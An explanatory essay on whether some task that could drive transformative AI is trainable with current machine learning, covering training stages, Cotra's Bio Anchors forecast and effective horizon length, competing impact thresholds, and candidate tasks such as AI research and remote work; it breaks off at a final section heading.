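# Whether a Task That Could Drive Transformative AI Can Be Trained for with Current Machine Learning

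## What it means for a task to be trainable with current machine learning

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many people who forecast its arrival estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system, then look for the year in which some company could pay for them. They usually also assume, without much argument, that a suitable training task exists. But somebody has to pick that task, collect examples of it or build a setting in which a model can practise, and score the attempts. This is easy for some kinds of work, but for others nobody yet knows how to do it, and cheaper computing does not obviously help.

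### How a model learns a task

Programmers can write exact instructions for searching a database, but nobody has managed to do so for telling photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Developers instead train a neural network to do it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes this training as trial and error on a massive scale. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. The network receives a photograph and produces a guess. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have brought the guess closer to the right answer. After perhaps a million labelled photographs, the network sorts new ones correctly. A network's architecture is the set of calculations it performs and their order. Most current language models use an architecture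 called the transformer.

Developers of large models typically train them in stages, each of which needs a different kind of input. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Training of the kind used to tell dogs from cats needs a correct answer for every example, as *Machine learning and deep learning* (2021) explains, and people normally have to supply those answers. Text prediction doesn't need this labour because the next token in the text is the answer, so pretraining mainly needs a large volume of text. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, which *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) equates to roughly 3,000 years of reading at human speed.

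A pretrained model has learned a great deal, but it only continues text in a plausible way, so it may respond to a customer's complaint with a second complaint. The next stage is therefore imitation, in which developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples of someone doing the job well, such as expert answers or worked solutions. The training calculations are the same as before, but the data is scarcer because imitation needs records of competent people at work. Those records must also include enough about the situation to determine the right action. A manager's recorded decisions are poor training data if the reasons for them came up in conversations that nobody wrote down.

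Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, so the model can in principle become better at it than anyone whose work it copied. But RL needs a practice environment, meaning a simulated or real setting with tasks in it, and a reward signal, which is the score. The score can come from people or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program gives the right output. Since people are slow, developers often collect a limited number of human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use this "reward model" for most of the scoring.

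RL also needs a lot of attempts. *Machine learning and deep learning* places RL's great successes in "closed world environments such as games". Games suited RL because the rules are fixed, a computer can determine who won, and thousands of copies can run at once. Cotra reports that AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years' worth of play. Few human occupations have a simulator that could supply even a small fraction of that experience.

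Pretraining and imitation make RL far more practical outside games. A network with random parameters would respond to a programming exercise with gibberish and fail every test, and gradient descent can't improve the network if every score is zero. After the earlier stages, some attempts succeed, so the scores can be used to tell better attempts from worse ones.

### The four requirements

A task is "ML-friendly" if developers can supply what these stages need, which amounts to meeting three conditions. A fourth requirement is unrelated to machine learning, but unless the task also meets it, the other three matter little to someone forecasting transformative AI.

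1. There is an efficient architecture: a network design that can carry out the task, and for which training finds good parameters without an absurd amount of computation.
2. There is enough data. Either records of the task exist in bulk, or developers can build an environment in which the model generates its own experience.
3. There is a well-shaped reward signal, one that scores attempts accurately and arrives soon enough for training to connect the score with the behaviour that earned it.
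4. The task is important enough that AI systems doing it well, in large numbers, would transform the world.

Engineers have used checklists of this sort for years. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) offers one for deciding whether a problem suits machine learning. Its criteria include well-defined inputs and outputs, large data sets that exist or can be created, and clear feedback with definable goals. Another criterion, which is easy to overlook, is that what the model has to learn should not change rapidly over time. Dogs, for example, look much as they did ten years ago, but a scientific field or a market changes partly because of what the people in it do. Examples of good work in such areas therefore become outdated, and this may happen fastest in the kinds of work that matter most.

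The first three conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A more efficient learner needs fewer examples. An accurate simulator can use computing power to generate data. When the true result of an action takes years to appear, a person who understands the work may be able to score the action immediately. Cotra compares this to raising small children, who mostly want approval now; adults can give that approval for homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come much later. Whether a task is trainable therefore depends partly on how much computation the training requires, and slow feedback can multiply that amount.

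The question can now be put exactly. Is there at least one task that meets all four requirements at the same time?

A single trainable task that could drive transformative AI would be enough to settle the question, whereas a long list of jobs that nobody can train a model for leaves it open. But the same task has to be both trainable and capable of driving transformative AI, and there is some reason to fear that these requirements conflict. The work that Cotra thought most clearly within reach of existing methods was "naturally broken up into short, fairly repetitive chunks", with an obvious source of examples or place to practise. Work that could remake an economy tends to be long and unrepetitive, and experts disagree about whether a given piece of it was any good.

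The "task" may also be a set of tasks. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky thought it unlikely that developers would get to transformative AI through one master training run on the hardest work people do. He expected narrower systems to spread through the economy, gather data as they went, and gradually take on more, until some combination of them could automate enough of science and technology. If he is right, the question of trainability applies to all the tasks that the combination has to cover, and a single untrainable one could still delay transformative AI.

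### Two questions that are easy to mistake for this one

Whether a task is trainable is separate from whether anyone can afford the computing power. A company could have all the processors it could use but no way of scoring the work it wants done, or a perfect training set-up that costs more than the world's annual output. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky writes that a developer also needs a way to give the AI a huge number of "tries" at the key task. He lists this as perhaps the most important requirement besides computing power, and adds that it may turn out to be prohibitively difficult.

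Cotra's 2020 report "Bio Anchors", a draft written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky also worked, is the landmark attempt to estimate when training a transformative model will become affordable. In its central scenarios, she used the computing power of the human brain as a guide to how large the model would be, and extrapolated from existing neural networks to estimate how much training it would need. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending to find when some project could pay for that training. She told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that her estimates of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. By Karnofsky's summary, the report gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2055. The later retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats that date as now implausibly late. Cotra mostly assumed that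 data and practice environments could be obtained, but she told Filan that affordable computation was only a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, and that missing data or environments could delay it even when the computation was affordable and developers knew how they would train the model.

Karnofsky later went further, writing in his piece on bounding timelines that the report "acts as if" computing power were the only major blocker, and that it probably isn't. In the comments under his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, an answer to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a commenter who had built benchmarks for language models argued that the field had been lucky with GPT-3, because predicting the next word happened to be a useful training task for which huge amounts of data already existed. The commenter added that nobody knew what the equivalent would be for general intelligence,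 or whether it existed. Karnofsky agreed that datasets and environments were a plausible major blocker and called this one of the most compelling objections to the report.

He stood by the report's estimates anyway. If computing power became plentiful and data became the obstacle, he expected money and talent to shift to data, with several decades to solve the problem. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any particular task is trainable, and it is weaker for shorter forecasts. Karnofsky himself thought that 15 years might not be long enough to assemble the right data and environments. Anyone who expects transformative AI within five years cannot rely on this argument and has to identify a trainable task.

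The other mistaken question is whether AI can do everything a human can. People often use the term artificial general intelligence for a system that could. Cotra told Filan that a "virtual human", able to do whatever a remote worker does about as well and as cheaply, would be sufficient for a transformation but not quite necessary. A transformative model might be superhuman at some things and have gaps elsewhere. So a leading model's failure at some everyday skill proves little, unless the important task depends on that skill. Success across a wide range of school and university exams also proves little, since sitting exams would not transform anything.

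### A call centre and a drug company

Cotra described in detail how a model could be trained to answer customer service calls. Developers would first train a language model on a large, general collection of text until it writes sensible English. They would then train it further to predict what human representatives said in transcripts of recorded calls. Next, they would connect it to live calls, turning speech into text and the model's text back into speech, with a person ready to take over. Finally, they would keep improving it with RL, using ratings from customers or supervisors and a reward model trained to predict those ratings. Developers later built chat assistants in much the same order.

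The task easily meets the machine learning conditions. Existing architectures can handle conversation, and companies have many recorded calls and add more every day. Calls usually last a few minutes, so a rating arrives soon after the behaviour it rates. Cotra suspected that the real delay was even shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is how to produce coherent English, where feedback comes with nearly every word, and because the right reply often depends on what the customer has just said and hardly at all on how the call will end. The ratings are imperfect, since a customer may give low marks to a correct but unwelcome answer, but they broadly track good service.

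The task lacks importance. A company that automated its call centre would save money, but the wider world would change little. Cotra guessed that networks trained on short tasks like this one could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, including personal assistance, routine research support and dexterous factory work. Together, these changes would still fall well short of an industrial revolution.

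Running a drug company is close to the opposite case. If AI systems could do it much better than people, across many companies at once, they would at least come close to meeting the fourth requirement. Pretraining poses no special problem, because there is plenty of text about chemistry, clinical trials and business. Imitation is already difficult, because relatively few people have led such companies, each made only a few decisions that mattered, and the written record leaves out much of what they knew at the time.

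RL would work less well. A medicine can take a decade or more to get from the laboratory to patients, so one attempt at the whole job could take that long. Developers could not speed it up in simulation without a simulator that correctly predicts what a new compound does in the human body, and having one would mean that a good part of the company's work was already done. It would also be hard to tell from the final outcome how good the chief executive's decisions were. If the company does well, the chief executive may have chosen the right research programme, inherited it from a predecessor, or been lucky when a competitor's trial failed. Such accidents would average out over millions of companies, but with only a few hundred, training would reward a good deal of luck.

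That does not quite rule the task out, because a model need not be trained on the whole task at once. Cotra pointed out that people make a similar decision, whether to sell a company, through short steps of explicit reasoning. They might reason that the offer is good because the firm is not worth more, and that it is not worth more because there is no good plan for finding new users. A model might learn to take steps of that length, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train on the conclusions until it could reach them directly. Parts of a drug company's work would suit this well. A laboratory can check fairly quickly whether a molecule binds to its target, and a statistician can check the design of a trial before it starts. There is no such check for the choice of which disease to spend the next ten years on. A reviewer can say whether the reasoning looks sound, but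 many drugs have failed even though experienced people thought the reasoning behind them looked sound.

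## How large an impact a task must have, and whether one task is enough

Automating call centres would change too little to count as transformative, while running every drug company much better might change enough. Many tasks with effects between these two would count under some thresholds but not others. Forecasters have used different thresholds, and Cotra changed hers. More tasks qualify under a lower threshold, including some that are easier to train for, so people who seem to disagree about when transformative AI will arrive may partly be disagreeing about how to define it.

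### Where forecasters set the bar

Cotra's 2020 report is about a "transformative model", which the research organisation Epoch AI summarises as a single trained model that would have an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if run in many copies. In economic terms, that meant growth about ten times as fast. Raising growth from 3% to 30% a year, for example, would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three. Cotra took the definition to imply that if such a model were trained in 2020, the world economy would double by about 2024.

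She saw two ways for a model to have that effect. It could automate a wide range of jobs, so that large parts of the economy could switch almost immediately to the faster pace at which AI workers think. Or it could speed up research on a technology that would transform the economy, such as manufacturing with atomic precision. In the second case, Cotra wanted research to speed up "by much more than ten-fold", because growth rises only after people have developed the new technology and put it to use. If the technology were 50 years away at the ordinary pace, researchers working ten times as fast would still need five years, and to finish in two they would have to work 25 times as fast. She pictured an automated scientist or engineer that could do the hardest parts of the work and quickly absorb new ideas.

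This bar excludes the short, repetitive work that Cotra thought existing methods could already handle. She also thought that a model could meet the bar by either route only if it learned unfamiliar subjects about as efficiently as a person does, and she expected that ability to be expensive to train.

Karnofsky sets the bar at automating essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement. He called this PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and allowed it to be one system or a collection of them. He reasoned that developers could copy an AI scientist as often as their computers allowed, so the world would suddenly have far more scientists, whose discoveries would include better AI scientists. PASTA would not need to sell insurance or teach a class, but it would need to do nearly everything research involves,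 including ordering materials, running experiments and noticing when the apparatus is faulty. A system that proposed excellent hypotheses and left the rest to people would speed up science only as far as those people could keep up.

In 2022 Cotra lowered her threshold. She now thought that automating most of the tasks in machine learning research and engineering would be enough, if this made AI progress many times faster. In her deliberately simplified example, a field that needs ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist would need only about one if AI systems doing this work made it ten times faster. The world would then reach the older, higher threshold soon after the new one. Cotra listed this change first among her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and she thought this field was unusually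 well suited to training on short tasks. The model also might not need to learn new subjects as efficiently as a person does, because it could stay close to what it had practised in training.

Programming, computational experiments and the design of training methods all qualify under the 2022 bar, and none of them needs a laboratory. But machine learning research would not itself be an industrial revolution. It qualifies only because people expect it to produce a system that can do science or most jobs, and developers would still have to train that system. Faster researchers might find a better architecture or a way to learn from less data, but they could not make a clinical trial finish sooner. So the lower bar is about right if developers lack only an idea for training that system. If they lack data that comes slowly from the physical world, making AI research ten times as fast would still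 leave most of the ten years in Cotra's example.

### Whether one trainable task is enough

A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, greghb, thought the field had been lucky with GPT-3. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that developers can usually get more data by spending money. He said there would be exceptions, but he needed this to be true only for "at least one transformative or dangerous task". He later added that past failures to find the right data showed only that the problem was too hard for the effort people had made so far, and gave no reason to think that every such task would need data that is hard to get.

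The logic is sound, but how much it helps depends on how many such tasks there are and whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20% chance of being trainable. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is trainable is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the same obstacle blocks either all five or none, that probability is still 20%. For an intermediate case, suppose there is a 50% chance that one obstacle blocks all five and, if it doesn't, each task has an independent 40% chance of being trainable. Each task still has a 20% chance overall, and the probability that at least one is trainable is about 46%.

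greghb thought the tasks might well share an obstacle. He borrowed an idea from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. One problem "reduces" to another if a method for solving the second would also solve the first. There is a famous class of problems, called NP-complete, that all reduce to one another, so an efficient method for any of them would be an efficient method for all. greghb suggested that most transformative tasks may be related in this way. Language tasks offered him a hint: a system that can answer any question can also translate, because someone can ask it how to say a passage in French. A long list of tasks might therefore really be one task under several names, with one body of missing data. He called this speculative, and said that it was far from a tight argument.

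His example works in only one direction, because a general question-answerer can translate but a translator can't answer general questions. Developers also built useful translation systems without solving question answering first. To show that either all the tasks are feasible or none are, greghb would need reductions in both directions. Even then, Kokotajlo could reasonably reply that if the tasks were equivalent, developers could pick the one with the best data, and a model that mastered it could do the others too. Greghb's argument is a good reason not to treat five tasks as five separate chances, but it doesn't show that the data is missing for all of them.

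Some newer evidence suggests that a model's ability can vary a great deal within one occupation. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns software engineering tasks that need little original thought and have results that are easy to check. The author expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time at reasonably difficult tasks of this kind that would take people years or even decades, and 90% of the time at those that would take hours or days. This is a forecast, but it draws on progress the author had already seen, and the author expected much less on work that is harder to check. greghb could fairly reply that the remaining work, which needs new ideas and cannot be checked easily, matters most.

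Karnofsky agreed that AI need not replicate everything people can do, but he wasn't very sympathetic to what he called Kokotajlo's "implied position" that there are lots of transformative tasks and only one is needed. He wrote that anyone who claims there are "5+ independent tasks" of this kind has to ask why transformative events have been so rare. He listed three such events: the emergence of humans, the Agricultural Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's wording commits him only to the existence of one suitable task, so the objection applies only to the stronger claim that there are many.

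Even against the stronger claim, history is ambiguous. The number of past transformations depends on how many tasks would transform the world if automated, and on how many of those anyone was able to automate. If five such tasks existed but all were out of reach until machines could learn, the historical record would look the same. The objection works better against casual claims that some particular task is important enough. Cotra notes that technology has taken over most of the labour people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, and that past waves of automation seem to have had little long-term effect on the share of people who can find work, because new jobs appeared. Farming was a far larger part of the economy than most tasks on anyone's list today, and its mechanisation still took a long time to change the world. Someone who thinks that automating bookkeeping would be transformative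 has to explain why bookkeeping is different. Someone who makes the same claim about scientific research can at least answer that research produces further automation.

Kokotajlo came close to this view later in the same exchange. He wanted to extend Cotra's model to cover several kinds of transformative task and their effects on one another, since everything else might come soon after research sped up. Four of the five chances in the calculation would then depend heavily on the fifth.

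His phrase "or dangerous" also widens the question. A model that could break into computer networks might do terrible damage without making the economy grow. Someone preparing for catastrophes should count such tasks, but they are little help in predicting when an industrial revolution could happen.

### Why a trainable task may change little

Writing code met the machine learning conditions early. Cotra reports that by July 2020, TabNine had trained a code-completion model on about 2 million GitHub files, and Microsoft had trained another on 1.2 billion lines of code. She suggested that developers could improve such models with RL by checking whether the code ran and passed its tests. She judged the models of the time "a little bit useful" for routine programming.

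The tools have become far more capable since then, but their effect is still smaller than the increase in coding would suggest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

Part of the explanation is probably that writing code is only one step in making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, find out why it fails on a customer's machine and agree to release it. Let *f* be the share of the total work that a step takes up and *s* the factor by which that step gets faster. If the other steps stay the same, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

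1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

If coding takes 40% of the time on a project, reducing that time to zero would make the project at most 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. If activity were the same as speed, a 180% increase in activity would make coding 2.8 times as fast and the project about 1.35 times as fast. That is close to the 30% rise in releases, but the 40% is only an illustration and the agreement may be a coincidence.

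The formula assumes that people keep working in the same way, but they may change how they work when coding is fast. A team can build three versions of a product and see which one customers like, instead of spending a month arguing about the design. Coding then replaces some of the other work, which raises the ceiling. The speed-up can also be smaller than the formula gives if code reviewers are already busy and nobody else can do their work. Downloads are further limited because potential users have only so much time and may already have a program that does the job. The figures also come from a period in which people still did much of the work, so we can't tell from them what would happen if AI did all of it.

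By the same arithmetic, AI would have to do a very large share of the work to meet the bars for transformative AI. To make research ten times as fast while people do their remaining share at the old pace, AI has to take over at least 90% of the work. The 25-fold speed-up in the earlier example requires at least 96%. Automating "most" of the tasks in machine learning research could mean much less than that. If people kept 20% of the work and found no way to reduce it, progress could be at most five times as fast, even with unlimited AI labour. Computing power can also limit progress, since a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers still has to wait for its processors to finish the experiments. Mathematics has a different problem, which is that most proofs have no direct effect on what an economy can produce, even though a computer can check a formal proof very reliably.

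### Research or broad automation

Karnofsky's bar and Cotra's 2022 bar both single out research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against this emphasis, which they also find among the AI industry's leaders, in Epoch AI's essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI could benefit humanity in five ways, and they count three of these as research: biology, neuroscience and economics. They expect most of AI's economic value to come instead from doing ordinary jobs across the economy.

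By their account, research and development has historically contributed only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. The rest came from other sources, such as giving workers more and better equipment, so a technology that improved only research would leave most of the usual sources of growth untouched. They also argue that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, because most of it requires more than pure reasoning. A researcher must also act independently, work with images and other kinds of information, and keep a long project coherent. In their view, by the time AI could do all of that, it could also do most other jobs, and doing those jobs would be worth more.

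The usual reply is that research compounds. A machine that does a warehouse worker's job adds that worker's output, whereas a better way of running warehouses can spread to all of them at almost no extra cost. AI research can compound further, because the AI it produces can carry out the next round of research. The historical share is also a poor guide to what would happen if the amount of research rose a hundredfold in a few years, since it comes from a time when the number of researchers grew slowly.

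Compounding does not guarantee acceleration, though, because later discoveries tend to take more work than earlier ones. Suppose AI systems double their own ability in 12 months, and that twice the ability means twice as much research per month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 9 months and the one after that just under 7. If each takes three times as much research as the last, the next two take 18 months and then 27. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on that multiplier, and on whether computing power and experiments can keep up with the AI systems' growing ability.

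The two sides are partly answering different questions, since most of the value could come from broad automation even if research was what made broad automation possible. For trainability, the essay's important claim is that nobody can automate research without being able to automate most other work. If that is true, automating AI research is not an easier route, and Cotra's lower bar is about as hard to reach as her old one. The claim is most convincing for a scientist's whole job and weaker for machine learning, where nearly all the work happens on computers and where Cotra asked only for most of the tasks. But asking for less also lowers the possible speed-up, so a defender of the lower bar has to show that the tasks left to people are few or quick enough for progress to go many times faster.

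### Candidate tasks

Forecasters most often put AI research first among the candidate tasks, though in October 2026 Epoch AI still answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate it. Progress in laboratory science depends heavily on the speed of physical work. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that AI will accelerate biology, but that scientists must first make experiments easier and faster to run, which will take both machine learning and new laboratory methods.

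General remote work comes closest to the first route in Cotra's 2020 bar. There may be enough computers to run it, since Epoch AI also reported that the current build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. This does not show that the agents could do the workers' jobs. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, an estimate Erdil expected most people to find aggressive.

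The list includes persuasion because it could be dangerous and because changing what people believe can have very large effects. It also includes physical labour because so much of the economy depends on it. Cotra thought robots could be trained for factory work that includes tying knots, gluing and folding. Older robots could not do these tasks reliably because each item differs slightly from the next. Developers could do part of the training in simulation, as OpenAI did for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. The entries below are judgements about each kind of work as a whole, and some parts may be much easier.

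| Candidate | Efficient architecture | Enough data | Accurate, timely reward | Transformative impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Likely for programming and routine experiments, which suit language models; unproven for choosing research directions | Code is plentiful and computers can run new experiments; few records explain why researchers chose a project | Fast for engineering, where tests give a score; slow for ideas that pay off only in large experiments | Meets Cotra's 2022 bar if labour is the main limit on progress; meets the higher bars only through the systems it produces |
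| Laboratory science | Likely for reading and planning; less clear for predicting what happens in a living body | Papers are plentiful; failed experiments and practical technique often go unrecorded, and new results cost time and materials | Fairly fast for a single measurement; years for a medicine or a broad theory | Meets Karnofsky's bar if AI, robots and people can together do the physical work fast enough |
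| General remote work | Likely for language and software; uncertain for learning a new job over months | Companies hold many documents and recordings, but much is private and leaves out the reasons for decisions | Mixed: an accountant can check a balance at once, but a business plan may take years to prove itself | Meets Cotra's 2020 bar if it covers a wide swathe of jobs; automating a few occupations would not |
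| Persuasion | Likely, because conversation suits existing language models | Arguments are plentiful; records of who changed their mind are scarcer, though developers can pay people to take part in trials | A survey gives a quick score, but may not predict lasting beliefs or behaviour | Doubtful: it could shift votes, sales or power without raising output |
| Physical labour | Likely for short, repeated movements; uncertain for one model that does varied manual work | No store of touch and movement data compares with internet text; simulation fills part of the gap | Often fast, since a camera can show whether a part fits; slower for wear and rare accidents | Large if it covers many jobs, especially together with remote work, but manufacturers must first build the robots |

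## Effective horizon length: how slow feedback raises the cost of training

For several of the candidate tasks, the result that matters arrives long after the work that produced it. In principle, a developer could wait for each result, or simulate the intervening period, and train on the outcome. But training needs an enormous number of results, and the model often has to keep running while they develop. Cotra's 2020 report estimates what this would cost.

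### The formula

Cotra estimated the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, needed to train a model as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does in each "subjective second". Epoch AI explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can process in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second of a language model's training is three or four words of text, however fast the computer processes them.

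A model with P parameters needs K × P^α pieces of feedback, where K and α are constants based on how much data existing networks of different sizes have needed. In one worked example, Cotra set K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. With those values, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many pieces of feedback.

Cotra defines the effective horizon length, H, as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition in full. She measured H in subjective seconds. Epoch AI suggests that if the task is to decide whether a sentence is true or false, the effective horizon might be the length of the sentence.

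The total computation needed for training is proportional to H. Training makes a long series of small changes to the model's parameters, and each change needs some evidence that it helps. The model's size determines how many pieces of evidence are needed, H is the amount of experience behind each piece, and F is the computation needed per second of experience. Suppose one training set-up scores a model after every minute of work, and another scores the same model once every 24 hours. If the scores are equally informative, the second set-up needs 1,440 times as much computation.

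Cotra listed things other than delay that can make H long: noisy or biased scores, actions whose results depend on chance, and rare but very important situations. A model that answers emergency calls might meet a certain kind of emergency once in a thousand calls. Each call lasts a few minutes, but the model may have to handle thousands before anyone can tell whether a change improved its response to that emergency.

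### One second or several years

Cotra called H her "biggest source of uncertainty" and thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. The low end is close to the horizon length for training language models to predict text. The high end comes from her suspicion that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution shaped over generations lasting months or years. She divided the range into three classes, each covering a factor of a thousand.

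| Class | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training cost | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 20% |

The other 35% went to different ways of estimating the cost and to the possibility that all the estimates were too low. The table takes its lower limit for the long class from Epoch AI because the 8.8 hours in Cotra's text does not fit a median of one year.

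The compute estimates are medians of probability distributions, and putting single values into the formula does not reproduce them exactly. Cotra's central estimates of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, with the values of K and α above, give about 2 × 10³², 2 × 10³⁵ and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP for the short, medium and long classes. Epoch AI's summary gives different medians for two of the classes, 10³² FLOP for the short and 10³⁷ FLOP for the long. In every set of figures, the long class needs at least a hundred thousand times as much compute as the short class.

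At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the price Cotra used for 2020, her median short-horizon run would have cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Her median medium-horizon run would have cost 3,000 times as much. Her forecast therefore depended on costs falling and budgets growing. By Epoch AI's summary, she expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, algorithms to become twice as efficient every two to three years, and spending to double every two years after 2025. As long as all three trends continue, a run that costs a thousand times as much becomes affordable about eight years later. But Cotra also assumed that spending on one run would never exceed 1% of the largest economy's output and that hardware prices would eventually level off. Once spending and prices reach those limits, affording another thousandfold increase could take far longer.

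Training in the long class would also look very different from anything developers do now. Cotra imagined several copies of a model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, with training favouring whatever earned the most reward. Or a model might spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result. To finish such a run in a reasonable time, developers would have to fit years of the model's experience into a few hours. Only a tiny fraction of the training could then involve people, or anything else that happens at the speed of the physical world.

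### Whether cost rises in proportion to the horizon

The formula assumes that doubling H doubles the compute needed for training. The main theoretical reason to believe this is that longer horizons make the evidence noisier. When a reward arrives, the training algorithm has to assign credit for it to earlier actions. If it spreads the credit over a hundred actions, most of them probably had little to do with the reward, so the estimate of how to change the parameters becomes less reliable. As *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* puts the argument, the variance of this estimate grows with the horizon, and removing it takes proportionally more samples.

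Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this idea directly on a toy problem. An agent saw pictures of handwritten digits one at a time and received an immediate reward of 1 for each one it labelled correctly. To make the problem harder, the researchers had the algorithm also credit each action with later rewards, over a horizon h that they varied from 1 to 256. The pictures were unrelated to one another, so an action could not affect later rewards and the extra credit only added noise.

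They derived how the variance of the training signal should depend on h. In simplified form, it is

A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

where A is the noise that belongs to the task and B measures the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the expression in brackets is zero, because all the credit goes to the right action. At h = 100 it is about 98. Ignoring the small 1/h term, variance is a constant plus an amount proportional to h, and the number of samples needed should follow the same pattern.

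The number of digits the agent had to see before its failure rate fell to 1% rose roughly linearly with the horizon, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. The constant matters when horizons are short. If a task with horizon h needs 100 + h samples, raising h from 1 to 2 makes almost no difference, whereas raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 nearly doubles the total. Cotra's formula has no such constant, so it may exaggerate the savings from shortening an already short horizon, but it should be about right for the long horizons that account for most of her uncertainty.

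A toy problem with independent pictures leaves out a lot, as Hilton and colleagues acknowledge. In particular, it removes the need to explore. An agent that has to discover a sequence of 50 correct steps before it earns any reward has a harder problem than noise, because it may never earn one. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* points to mathematical guarantees for simple learning agents in which the experience needed grows faster than the length of the task. One of them limits the total reward an agent loses while learning, and this limit grows with the length of the task to the power of 3/2 but only with the square root of the agent's total experience. Under that guarantee, an agent would need eight times as much experience to keep its average loss within a fixed limit on a task twice as long. These guarantees describe the worst case, and real agents often do much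 better, but they are a reason to treat proportional growth as a simplification that could underestimate the cost of training.

The digit experiment also fixed the horizon in advance, unlike a real task. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* speculates that the relevant horizon is the delay between the actions the agent is currently learning and their reward, and that this delay may grow during training. A beginner learns skills with quick feedback first and those with slow feedback later. If this is right, a training run could progress with little compute for a long time, then need much more just as it reached the skills that make a task important.

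### Tasks that combine long and short horizons

StarCraft players use their reflexes throughout a game, make tactical decisions several times and choose an overall strategy perhaps once. Most other work also involves skills that play out over different lengths of time. The effective horizon for the whole task is an average of the skills' horizons, weighted by how much training experience each skill needs.

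Cotra described differing opinions about how that average would turn out. Some people expected short-horizon training to dominate, because predicting text or other data would teach a model nearly all the concepts it needed, and a little further training would teach it the rest. Others expected long-horizon training to dominate, because if even 1% of the experience has to consist of year-long attempts, the average is at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days, however short the rest is. Cotra leaned toward the long-horizon view when she began her report and later became very uncertain.

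The third opinion was that skills with longer horizons would need steadily less data. Her example has ten tiers of horizon, each ten times longer than the last, from 1 second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). Each tier accounts for a share q of the data not used by shorter tiers, and the last tier accounts for all the rest. With q = 0.8, one-second skills account for 80% of the data, ten-second skills for 16%, and hundred-second skills for 3.2%. The table gives her results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, along with results for two other values of q, calculated the same way.

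| Share q | Data left for the longest tier | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 1 part in 7 | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 1 part in 512 | 25 days |
| 0.8 | about 1 part in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 part in a billion | 9 seconds |

The average horizon for q = 0.2 is about 150,000 times the average for q = 0.8, so training costs about 150,000 times as much. With q = 0.8, each tier except the last gets a fifth as much data as the one before, but its horizon is ten times as long, so it adds twice as much to the average. The longest tier receives a two-millionth of the data and still accounts for more than half of the cost. The long tiers stop dominating the cost only at q = 0.9, where the data shrinks tenfold at each step.

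In this example, q stands for how well what a model learns on short tasks transfers to longer ones. If it transfers well, the model needs only a few long attempts to complete its training. Nobody has measured q for a transformative task, and it may not have a single value, since transfer from minute-long to hour-long tasks could be much better than transfer from month-long to year-long ones. Two experts who disagree moderately about q for the same task could end up with forecasts that are decades apart. Cotra found that differing intuitions about transfer were an important source of disagreement among the people she talked to.

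The result also depends on how long the longest tier is. If no practice task lasts longer than a million seconds, or about 12 days, even q = 0.2 gives an average of only about three days. A developer could therefore make training much cheaper by finding a way to leave out the longest tasks.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

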